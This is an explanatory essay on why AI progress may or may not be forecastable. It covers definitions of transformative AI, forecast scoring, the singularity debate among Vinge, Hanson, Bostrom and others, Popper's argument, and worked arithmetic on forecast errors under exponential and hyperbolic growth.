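# What limits forecasts of AI: fast growth, chaos and other sources of unpredictability

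## What AI forecasts predict and how they are judged

AI forecasts estimate how capable artificial intelligence will become, when it will pass particular milestones and what will happen as a result. Forecasters survey experts, run prediction markets and extrapolate trends in computing power and test results. Their answers differ by decades, and many people doubt that better methods would help, for two reasons. The speed claim is that AI is advancing too fast for anyone to foresee its future. The sensitivity claim is that nobody can foresee the course of AI because causes too small to notice have large effects on it.

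The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the speed claim famous in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity", while the sensitivity claim draws on the study of chaotic systems such as the weather. People often conflate the two, but they rest on different mechanisms and affect forecasts differently. Explaining these differences requires a few forecasting terms and a definition of the event that many AI forecasts concern.

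### Transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), which explains the priorities of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines the term in roughly this way but also allows a comparison with the agricultural revolution. Karnofsky defined it by its effects so that it would cover systems that lack many human abilities but still change the world. His more detailed definition gives several ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it could do, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do, for about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or earned more than half its wages. A third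 way is for a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself.

The industrial revolution is a higher bar than most readers suppose. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than anything around the Black Death or the two world wars. Other authors use "transformative" for smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) use "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity, "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, and "narrowly transformative" for irreversible change in one domain, such as the effect of nuclear weapons on war.

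According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity of at least three to five times the historical average. Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain. If the historical average is 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 3 to 5 per cent.

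Other definitions concern what AI systems can do, regardless of their economic effects. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, count AI as transformative if it replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, but they asked experts what AI could feasibly do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is also defined by capability, usually as a system able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. A laboratory could build a system that meets such a definition years before productivity statistics changed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, therefore distinguish between when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it begins to transform society. They note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades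 after factories first adopted electricity. So a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The choice of target can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They attribute the later date to deployment, which they take full automation to require. Deployment probably explains only part of the 69-year gap. Some of it may come from wording alone, because a 2016 round of the survey produced a similar gap (45 years against 120), and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the two questions in that round as logically equivalent.

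### Level, date and outcome forecasts

Forecasts also differ in the form of the answer. A level forecast is about how large a quantity will be on a given date, such as how much effective compute AI developers will have in 2030. A date forecast is about when a quantity or capability will reach a given mark, such as the year in which AI will fully automate AI research. An outcome forecast is about which of several distinct courses events will take, such as which developer will be the first to fully automate AI research.

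Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, effective compute triples even if the hardware stays the same. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, multiplies three yearly growth factors: about 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for spending and 3 for algorithms. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down to 10. This gives a level forecast that effective compute will reach about a thousand times its 2026 level by the end of the decade if that pace holds. The algorithmic factor is the most uncertain of the three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts it between 2 and 6, which would give a yearly product between 7.5 and 22.5.

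For the date, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) offers a worked case. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In its model the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of effective compute *E*:

*f* = 1 / (1 + (*E*½ / *E*)^*v*)

Here *E*½ is the effective compute at which AI can automate half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further compute turns into further automation. Going from 50 to 99 per cent of tasks requires multiplying *E* by 99^(1/*v*). METR takes 1/*v* to lie between 1.5 and 4.2, which gives a factor between about a thousand and about 240 million. If effective compute grew steadily at tenfold a year, this would take between three years and a little over eight. In the full model growth is not steady, because automation speeds up research. A date forecast of this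 kind therefore adds to a level forecast a threshold and a rule linking the level to the capability, and each brings its own uncertainty.

The milestone being forecast also needs careful definition. METR's model is built so that *f* approaches 100 per cent but never reaches it, so the model cannot give a year in which AI fully automates AI research. METR instead forecasts when *f* will pass 99 per cent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the median date of one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo. Software engineering is only part of AI research, so some of the gap between 2028 and 2032 may be due to the different milestones.

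Growth rates and thresholds can't settle which developer will reach a threshold first. METR's model has one series for human labour and one for compute, and doesn't include competing companies. An outcome forecast needs an account of each competitor and of what could put one ahead of the others. It is also either right or wrong about the company, whereas a date forecast can be a year off and still give some information about the date.

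### Probabilities, calibration and skill

A forecast can give a single value, called a point forecast, or assign probabilities to several values, called a probability forecast. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked for both kinds in a survey at three AI conferences in 2018. The median point answers were that AI could feasibly do 21.5 per cent of the tasks people were paid for at the time of the survey, 40 per cent five years later and 60 per cent after ten years. The survey also asked how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that AI could do half of all such tasks. The median answers were 5, 10 and 28.5 years. A straight line between the five-year and ten-year point answers reaches half of tasks after 7.5 years, somewhat earlier than the 10 years respondents gave for a 50 per cent chance. The probability answers also have a long tail on the late side, which a single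 date can't show.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. A good forecaster must be well calibrated, but so is one who always quotes the long-run average, which is useless for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The usual measure of forecasts is therefore the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, which rewards both calibration and the ability to tell these events apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome of each yes-or-no question, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible.

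Suppose a forecaster gives a probability that AI will reach each of five milestones within a year, and that in earlier years AI reached 40 per cent of comparable milestones on time. Someone who knew only that rate could give each milestone a probability of 0.4, and this forecast is the baseline.

| Forecast probability | Milestone reached? | Squared error of forecast | Squared error of baseline (0.4) |
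|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | no | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.3 | no | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | no | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average (Brier score) | | 0.102 | 0.240 |

Skill is how much better a forecast does than a simple baseline. Here it is 1 − 0.102/0.240, or about 0.58, which means the forecaster's error was about 58 per cent lower than the baseline's. If she had given the third milestone, which was not reached, a probability of 1 instead of 0.6, that one mistake would have raised her score to 0.23 and cut her skill to about 0.04.

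How good a forecast looks depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. If a quantity grows tenfold a year, almost any forecast is more accurate than "no change", so it is fairer to compare the forecast with a continuation of the recent trend. For forecasts of which developer will be first, a reasonable baseline is that the current leader stays ahead.

Forecast skill usually falls with lead time, and the forecast horizon is the lead time beyond which no skill remains. The horizon depends on the quantity being forecast. For example, forecasters can predict a year ahead that London will be warmer in July than in January, but not whether it will rain there on a given July afternoon.

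Scoring works best with many questions that resolve soon, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the only defensible position on its date was "one of very high uncertainty", and he put the chance of its arriving within 20 years at 10 per cent or more. The two statements are consistent, since a probability expresses uncertainty, but the forecast is hard to score. If his figure is read as exactly 10 per cent, it will score 0.81 if transformative AI comes by 2036 and 0.01 if it does not, and neither result would show whether 10 per cent was a sensible number. Testing models on past data has a similar problem. METR considers such a test of its own model probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. Sarma and colleagues list forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones among the ways to build a record, but caution that calibration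 on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about unprecedented events.

Even the intermediate questions need clear terms. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) observe that a forecast is usually not very useful unless its target is well specified and can be evaluated unambiguously. Their example of success is an extrapolation of computer chess ratings, which have an accepted scale.

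### What "unpredictable" has to specify

The claim that AI is unpredictable is incomplete until we specify the quantity being forecast, the precision required, the lead time and the forecaster, because changing any of these can change whether the claim is true.

Genewein and colleagues consider the growth of compute easier to forecast than the capabilities that will result from it. They also write that under exponential or hyperbolic growth (the kind whose percentage rate itself rises) "uncertainty margins rapidly explode". Yet the same report contains the thousandfold estimate for effective compute. The two are compatible if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten or so and the reader needs no more precision than that. Such a forecast may be good enough to judge whether effective compute in 2030 will exceed a hundred times its 2026 level, but it may be unusable for someone who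 needs the 2030 figure to within 20 per cent.

Even for a single quantity, it matters how far ahead a forecast looks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continued exponential growth in compute, data and algorithms as technically feasible until around 2030, but notes that experts disagree about whether algorithms can keep improving at the same pace, especially after that.

How predictable AI is depends partly on who is forecasting, because some forecasters have more information than others. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public evidence on leading AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which measures the length of task an AI can complete half the time. Outsiders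 therefore have seven data points for fitting a curve from compute to capability. Developers know their own training compute, so they may be able to forecast fairly well what a ministry cannot.

### Limits in principle and limits in practice

Costa's missing figures are a practical limit that better data would remove. The same may be true of much of the spread in current date forecasts. METR reports that a single parameter in the AI Futures Project's model, which governs whether the growth of time horizons speeds up, can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR argues that time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and that direct measurements of how much AI speeds up researchers would narrow the range.

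A limit in principle is one that would remain whatever data, models and computers anyone could obtain. The standard example is that no one can predict when a given radioactive atom will decay. Chaotic systems are harder to classify. Their equations contain no randomness, so perfect knowledge of the present would be enough to predict the future. But no measurement is perfect, and small errors grow exponentially, at a rate given by the Lyapunov exponent. Better instruments extend the forecast, but each tenfold gain in accuracy adds only about the same amount of time.

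People who make the speed claim or the sensitivity claim usually mean a limit in principle, and they often cite failed forecasts as evidence. Those failures cannot prove such a limit, because vague targets, missing data or careless work also make forecasts fail. Successful forecasts are more informative. If forecasters repeatedly beat a fair baseline for some quantity five years ahead, then no limit of either kind prevents skilful forecasts of that quantity that far ahead.

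## The claim that fast progress makes the future unknowable

Vernor Vinge gave the speed claim its best-known image, "an opaque wall across the future", at a NASA symposium in March 1993. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called its arrival a singularity because he expected it to be a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He used the image of the wall to describe the experience of "hard" science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology may do. These writers had once been able to place the unknowable millions of years ahead. By 1993, he thought, their most careful extrapolations reached it in the near future, and even stories of interplanetary empires seemed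 to belong to a post-human era.

Novelists' difficulty imagining the future is weak evidence for a limit on forecasting. A novel needs characters, motives and scenes, but a forecast may need only a date or a probability. A writer who cannot imagine an ordinary morning in 2060 might still sensibly estimate how much computing power people will have by then.

Vinge expected the wall partly because of speed. He argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would probably produce, within a century, developments that people had expected to take a million years.

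His other reason is that the minds driving this progress would be better than human minds as well as faster. He called a human-level mind running at high speed "weak superhumanity", and a mind that is more capable in some deeper way "strong superhumanity". To show how little speed alone might achieve, he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

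Vinge cared more about superhuman intelligence than about fast progress. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge remarked that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress. Without superhuman minds, Vinge thought, such progress would bring only a glut of technology that people never properly absorbed.

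Later writers often used "singularity" for change that is hard to predict, without requiring superhuman minds. According to Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Singularity University, an American education company, uses the word for the rapid disruption that follows when a new technology overtakes an old one, as digital photography overtook film. In this usage, exponential growth makes the disruption hard to anticipate.

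Genewein and colleagues make a similar argument in their 2026 report for Google DeepMind. They state that the future is unpredictable, and that the mean or median forecast "may not be very informative for decision-making" because margins of uncertainty widen very quickly under exponential or hyperbolic growth. This argument does not depend on superhuman minds, and would apply equally to bacteria growing in a dish. It is also a weaker claim than Vinge's, because a forecast with very wide margins can still rule out some outcomes.

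The same report predicts, fairly confidently, that the abilities of today's AI systems will become cheap and widely available. If the computing cost of a fixed task falls fourfold each year, a task that costs $1 billion now will cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Genewein and colleagues consider some degree of this change highly plausible even if their estimates are wrong by some orders of magnitude.

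### Speed, superintelligence and unpredictability

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to have Vinge's idea properly and critically examined. He invited 34 people to comment, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and an open discussion followed on a mailing list for two weeks that September. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished comments by eight of the participants under the same title.

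The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the eight, separated three theses that people were calling "the singularity". Verticality is the thesis that technological progress will at some point become extremely fast. Superintelligence is the thesis that people will create minds that surpass human intelligence. Unpredictability is the thesis that there is a point beyond which prediction fails. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom was not at all sure that unpredictability would hold even if the other two were true. He thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition, because doing so created a mental block.

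Bostrom also pointed out how strong the thesis is. It means that knowledge of the world after the singularity is impossible, not just that we have little of it now. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since nobody could tell which present actions would help.

Bostrom (1997) also noticed, in a mailing-list post, an odd consequence of defining the singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Under that definition, it never happens for a person who finds a meaningful prediction to make, however fast computing power grows. Whether a singularity happens in this sense therefore depends on the forecaster as much as on the world.

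Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another participant, later extended the philosopher's list to nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. Several concern growth: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, progress that becomes infinite in finite time, and the inflexion point at which an S-shaped curve stops accelerating. Others concern an "intelligence explosion" in which smarter systems keep improving themselves, the emergence of superintelligence, a shift to new forms of organisation, or a crisis caused by growing complexity.

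Only one of the nine definitions of the technological singularity that Sandberg lists is about prediction. He calls it the "prediction horizon" and attributes it to Vinge. He gives its cause as "rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence", which are two different explanations. Sandberg observes that writers often combine elements that would probably, but not necessarily, occur in parallel.

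Rapid change could come without superhuman minds. Bostrom imagined a world with mature nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) but no superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of 1998, but he and Vinge agreed that there would be no singularity. Forecasters in that world would face rapid change without having to understand minds beyond their own.

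Superhuman minds could also come slowly. Vinge (2005), in slides for a conference talk, contrasted a "hard takeoff", which might take less than 100 hours, with a "soft takeoff" that takes years. Machines that emerged over fifty years might be just as hard to understand as machines that emerged in a few days, and speed would then be a poor explanation for why people couldn't predict what they would do.

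### The argument from greater intelligence

The case for unpredictability that rests on superhuman minds runs as follows:

1. At some date, AI systems more capable than people will begin to determine what happens.
2. To predict what such a system will do, a forecaster must be able to work out what it would choose.
3. A forecaster who could do that would be as capable as the system, and no human is.
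4. So no human can predict what will happen after that date.

Vinge supported the idea mostly with analogies between people and animals. In one, superhuman minds would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to a goldfish. Hanson, commenting on this analogy, rejected the picture of a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand those well above it. He argued that goldfish do not understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract comprehension, which humans are capable of. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones, and humans are already general in this sense.

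Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that people could not develop them or follow an explanation of them. He did not think the limits of one person's memory ruled this out, because groups already manage systems that no single member understands. He expected no sharp horizon, writing that our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

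Hal Finney, who took part in the open discussion, thought that even insects do better than the analogy suggests. A butterfly has no idea of human society, but it avoids large animals, including people with nets. Its crude model of the world is right about the one thing about humans that matters to it. People might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything that goes on inside them.

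Hanson's reply is stronger on understanding than on prediction. A mathematician can follow a proof that she would never have found. The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, noted that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable. So we may be able to understand a superhuman plan once it is explained to us, even though we could not have guessed it.

Still, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition continued to favour the strong claim, but he found a more modest picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is not much deeper than a person but can draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He opened his reply with the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

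Hanson (1998), in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found this hard to object to and was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The 2005 slides again use comparative wording, describing what lies beyond the transition as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". They do not specify how much less, or about which things.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI, gave a better reason to doubt that forecasters must be able to reproduce a system's choices. He had been among the most extreme of the 1998 commentators and had written that he could not model the singularity. In his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence", he considered a chess game between Garry Kasparov and a much weaker player. A spectator who could predict all of Kasparov's moves could play as well as he does, so an ordinary spectator cannot predict them. But she can be confident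 that he will win, because she knows what he is trying to do and how good he is at it.

Kasparov's result is predictable because of his skill, and the prediction becomes safer as his advantage grows. A player who picked moves at random would be just as hard to predict move by move, but a spectator who knew the moves were random would expect that player to lose. So for at least one kind of question, greater intelligence makes the answer easier to predict, contrary to the argument that it makes the future unknowable.

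Chess is an unusually favourable case because everyone knows that Kasparov wants to win. Someone facing a very capable AI system with unknown goals could predict only that it would tend to achieve them, not what the outcome would be. Knowing the players' skill also doesn't help predict the winner when they are equally strong.

Bostrom was more hopeful about goals in 1998. He argued that the creators of a superintelligence should be able to influence its values, and that those values would determine the state the world settles into, unless the creators made a serious mistake. Such mistakes are a large part of what people now worry about. He also accepted that even someone who knew a system's values might be unable to work out which arrangement of matter would best satisfy them.

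Some predictions hold regardless of an AI system's goals. Nielsen defined prediction as giving different probabilities to different possible futures. Before the 1996 American election, for example, the evidence justified a very high probability, though not certainty, that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole. By this standard, ruling out some futures counts as prediction, and the laws of physics rule out many. Nielsen's examples included faster-than-light signals, which would allow communication with the past and are very probably impossible. Another is a machine that copies unknown quantum states. Physicists proved in 1982 that no such machine can exist, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. People can therefore keep discovering the limits of future technology without knowing what that technology will be.

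Nielsen wanted to add limits from computer science. For example, no ordinary computer can efficiently solve every case of a problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Some limits of this kind are only conjectured. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain search problems take exponentially longer as they grow, has long been a standard assumption about what computers cannot do, but nobody has proved it. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of it among the recent output of AI systems. If one of them holds up, the hypothesis can no longer be used to bound what later systems could compute. Proven limits don't carry this risk, but they tend to rule out feats that few people were forecasting anyway. Nielsen was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions.

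The argument that we cannot predict systems more intelligent than ourselves applies, at most, to what happens after those systems arrive. As long as humans are still making the important decisions, it gives no reason to doubt forecasts of when the systems will arrive or how much computing power developers will have until then. This distinction is less clear if AI systems do much of the research that leads to their successors. But the argument applies most to forecasts of outcomes that depend on the plans of a system whose goals we do not know.

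### Popper on future knowledge

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of human history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. This argument does not depend on rapid progress or superhuman minds. Popper was attacking the belief, which he found in Marxism among other places, that laws of history make its future predictable.

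The argument depends most on its middle step. Predicting the content of a discovery requires stating it, and anyone who can state it and show that it is right has already made it. Alasdair MacIntyre, in *After Virtue* (1981), illustrated the point with a man in the Old Stone Age who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, he describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and by doing so invents it. Popper extended the reasoning to machines, arguing that no predictor, human or mechanical, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. More capable AI would therefore face the same limit in predicting its own discoveries.

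Popper still accepted social predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as those of economics. He rejected predictions of history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence it. This allows fewer predictions about AI than it might seem to, because AI's future depends unusually heavily on new knowledge.

The argument is about the content of discoveries, which many forecasts do not need to predict. The Stone Age forecaster could have said, without inventing anything, that people would be moving heavier loads in a hundred years. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year for six decades. Hardly anyone at the start could have described the inventions that sustained this growth.

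Algorithms have also improved at a fairly regular pace. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet recognised objects in photographs more accurately than earlier systems, and the computation needed to match it has since fallen roughly threefold each year. Genewein and colleagues attribute most such gains to many small improvements, and less to a few breakthroughs. When many discoveries contribute to a total, a forecaster can predict the total well without being able to predict any one discovery, much as an insurer can estimate next year's claims without knowing who will crash.

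Forecasting is harder when a single discovery decides the question. Whether some new design will displace the neural networks of 2026, and which company will find it, depends on the content of a future discovery, which Popper showed no one can know in advance. A forecaster can still give a probability, perhaps based on how often such replacements have happened before, but she has few past cases to use.

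### The argument from speed

The remaining argument is the speed claim proper:

1. Technological progress is getting faster, and AI will make it faster still.
2. A given number of years will therefore contain more change than it used to.
3. The error of a forecast depends on how much change lies between the forecast and its target date, whatever the number of years.
4. So forecasts for a given number of years ahead will get worse.

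In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would drive "a century in a decade" of technological progress. If so, a ten-year forecast over that period would have to span as much change as a hundred-year forecast does at the old pace. And if forecast error depends only on the amount of change, a forecaster who could once predict with skill up to 20 years ahead could do so only up to two years ahead.

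Even if every premise is true, faster progress only reduces how many years ahead a forecaster can see. She can foresee as much change as before, but that change takes less time, so it may be harder to say what the world will be like in 2040. Faster progress can also make it easier to predict the year in which some milestones will be reached. If a milestone is 30 years away at the present pace, give or take 10, then at ten times the pace it is three years away, give or take one.

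Hanson doubted the first premise, which he read as the claim that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. He objected that the rate, measured by growth in world output, rose greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about 1900, though the processors, human brains, ran no faster. Computers then became enormously faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate. Hanson also noted that Vinge thought a few years would likely bring what most people would accept only for the next billion years.

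These were good objections in 1998, when computers did calculations for researchers but almost no research. AI systems now do some of the work themselves. Genewein and colleagues mention a proof, constructed with AI, that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also cite evidence that scores on many AI benchmarks have recently risen at an increasing pace. Quick proofs and software conversions do not establish that world output, which was Hanson's measure, will grow faster, but they do make the first premise much easier to accept for AI and for the fields where AI does the research.

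The second premise needs a similar restriction, because different parts of the world change at different speeds. The philosopher Max More, who also commented in 1998, argued that a superintelligence would still need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. He expected the "stickiness" of institutions to spread its effects over time, and predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Hanson added in the open discussion that people have always had more new ideas than they could put into practice, so the rate at which society absorbs change has long limited progress. If they are right, ten years might bring a century of progress in mathematics and perhaps fifteen years' worth in housing or law. Forecasts over the same period would then have to deal with more unfamiliar conditions for some quantities than for others.

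People seldom defend the third premise, that forecast error grows with the amount of change. Popper's argument offers some support for it. If knowledge grows faster, more of what will be true in ten years depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet, and forecasters can't know what those discoveries will be. A long run of change also gives a trend more chances to break.

A fast process can also be regular. Growth by a factor of 1.5 a year for sixty years multiplies the computing power that a dollar buys by more than 30 billion. Few quantities have changed more. The third premise implies that this one should have been among the hardest to forecast, but extending the trend would have worked fairly well for much of that time. A coin toss, meanwhile, involves no progress, and nobody can predict it reliably.

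Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* that predictability does not necessarily decrease with distance in time. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have reached her destination after five hours. A faster train would shorten these times without making her arrival any less certain.

Whether forecast error rises with the speed of progress is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a steady trend and a series of unrelated surprises. One way to test it is to take forecasts made the same number of years ahead, judge them against a fair baseline, and compare the results for technologies that improved at different rates. The result depends on how error is measured. A 20 per cent error in a quantity that grows a thousandfold is large in absolute terms but may amount to only a few weeks of growth.

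## What growth does to forecast errors

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but they stress how uncertain this is. Suppose the true rate is constant and somewhere between 8-fold and 12-fold a year. In five years, effective compute will have grown about 33,000-fold at the slower rate and 249,000-fold at the faster one, so forecasts of its level differ by a factor of 7.6. Forecasts of when it will reach a given level are much closer together. It will have grown 100,000-fold after 5.5 years at the slower rate and after 4.6 years at the faster one, a difference of 11 months.

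The forecaster knows as much in both cases. Whether her uncertainty matters depends on what the forecast is for. An economist who asks how many copies of today's AI systems the world could run in five years needs the level, and uncertainty of a factor of 7.6 may make the answer useless. A regulator who wants rules in force before developers pass a compute threshold needs the date, and could probably tolerate uncertainty of 11 months.

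### Exponential growth

A quantity that starts at *x*₀ and grows at a constant rate *g* reaches *x*₀e^(*gt*) after *t* years, so a forecaster who overestimates *g* by *d* will overestimate the level by a factor of e^(*dt*). The rate *g* is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so it is 2.08 for eightfold growth and 2.48 for twelvefold growth. These rates differ by 0.405, and an overestimate of that size makes the forecast too high by a factor of 1.5 after one year, 7.6 after five and 58 after ten.

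To forecast when the quantity will reach a mark *X*, the forecaster solves the same equation for time:

*T* = ln(*X*/*x*₀) / *g*

If a forecaster's growth rate is 10 per cent too low, her estimate of the time *T* to reach any given level will be 11 per cent too long. Faster growth shortens *T*, so the same percentage error amounts to fewer years. The table compares two quantities whose growth rates *g* a forecaster knows to within 10 per cent. One grows about as fast as the computing power that a dollar buys, and the other about as fast as effective compute.

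| | Grows about 1.5-fold a year | Grows about tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Level after five years, as a multiple of the start | 6.2 to 9.3 | 32,000 to 316,000 |
| Highest level divided by lowest | 1.5 | 10 |
| Time until a hundredfold rise | 10.3 to 12.6 years | 1.8 to 2.2 years |
| Gap between earliest and latest date | 2.3 years | 5 months |

The faster-growing quantity has the worse level forecast but the better date forecast. Fast growth makes it easier to predict when a quantity will reach a given milestone, such as a hundredfold increase, but only because the milestone arrives sooner. If each quantity had a milestone five years away, a 10 per cent error in its growth rate would move either date by about half a year.

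Forecasters may also be wrong about the starting level. Under exponential growth, a 1 per cent error at the start is still a 1 per cent error decades later, whereas in a chaotic system it would grow even though the system stays within bounds. An error by a factor of *c* shifts the forecast date for reaching any given level by ln(*c*)/*g* years, where *g* is the continuous annual growth rate, so the shift is smaller when growth is faster.

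Measurements of AI systems have large errors of this kind. In a note on the limits of its time-horizon measurements, METR (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, or about three and a half doublings. Horizons doubled roughly every seven months over the six years to early 2025, and at that pace the interval corresponds to about two years of progress. A regression described in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a more recent doubling time of about four months, which reduces this to 14 months. The same analysis finds that four growth curves fit the past data equally well but give very different forecasts, which is a separate problem from error in the starting measurement.

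Fast growth also makes a capability's date less sensitive to how much effective compute the capability needs. Not knowing that requirement to within a factor of ten adds a year of uncertainty to the date if compute grows tenfold a year, and nearly six years if it grows 1.5-fold a year. This is why the enormous range of compute requirements in METR's automation model spread its dates over only about five years.

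### Hyperbolic growth

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, the percentage growth rate may rise. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows how this can turn a standard economic model of research into an equation for hyperbolic growth. A simple equation of this type is d*x*/d*t* = 0.1*x*², where *t* is in years. When *x* is 1, it grows at 10 per cent a year, and when *x* is 10, at 100 per cent a year. If *x* starts at 1, the solution is *x* = 10/(10 − *t*), which reaches infinity at year 10.

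Now suppose that the true starting value is 1.01 and the forecaster measured it as 1.

| Year | Forecast from a start of 1 | True level from a start of 1.01 | True level above forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.04 | 2% |
| 9 | 10 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 9.8 | 50 | 99 | 98% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 10,100 | a factor of 101 |

The forecast of the level becomes worthless just before year 10, but the forecast of when the equation reaches a given level remains good. Starting from 1.01, the equation reaches infinity after 9.90 years, about five weeks earlier than the forecaster expected. It reaches every other level, such as 2 or 10,000, about five weeks early too.

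The reason is that growth in this equation depends only on the current level. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches 1.01 after about five weeks and then follows exactly the path of one that started at 1.01. A 1% error in the starting level therefore shifts the whole forecast by about five weeks. The resulting error in the level is the amount the quantity grows in five weeks, which is very small in year 1 and enormous just before year 10. With exponential growth, a starting error also shifts the forecast by a fixed time, but the quantity always grows by the same percentage in that time, so the percentage error stays constant.

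The date is somewhat more sensitive to the coefficient 0.1. The quantity reaches infinity after 9.1 years if the coefficient is 10 per cent higher, and after 11.1 years if it is 10 per cent lower, so a forecast made ten years ahead would still be right to within about a year.

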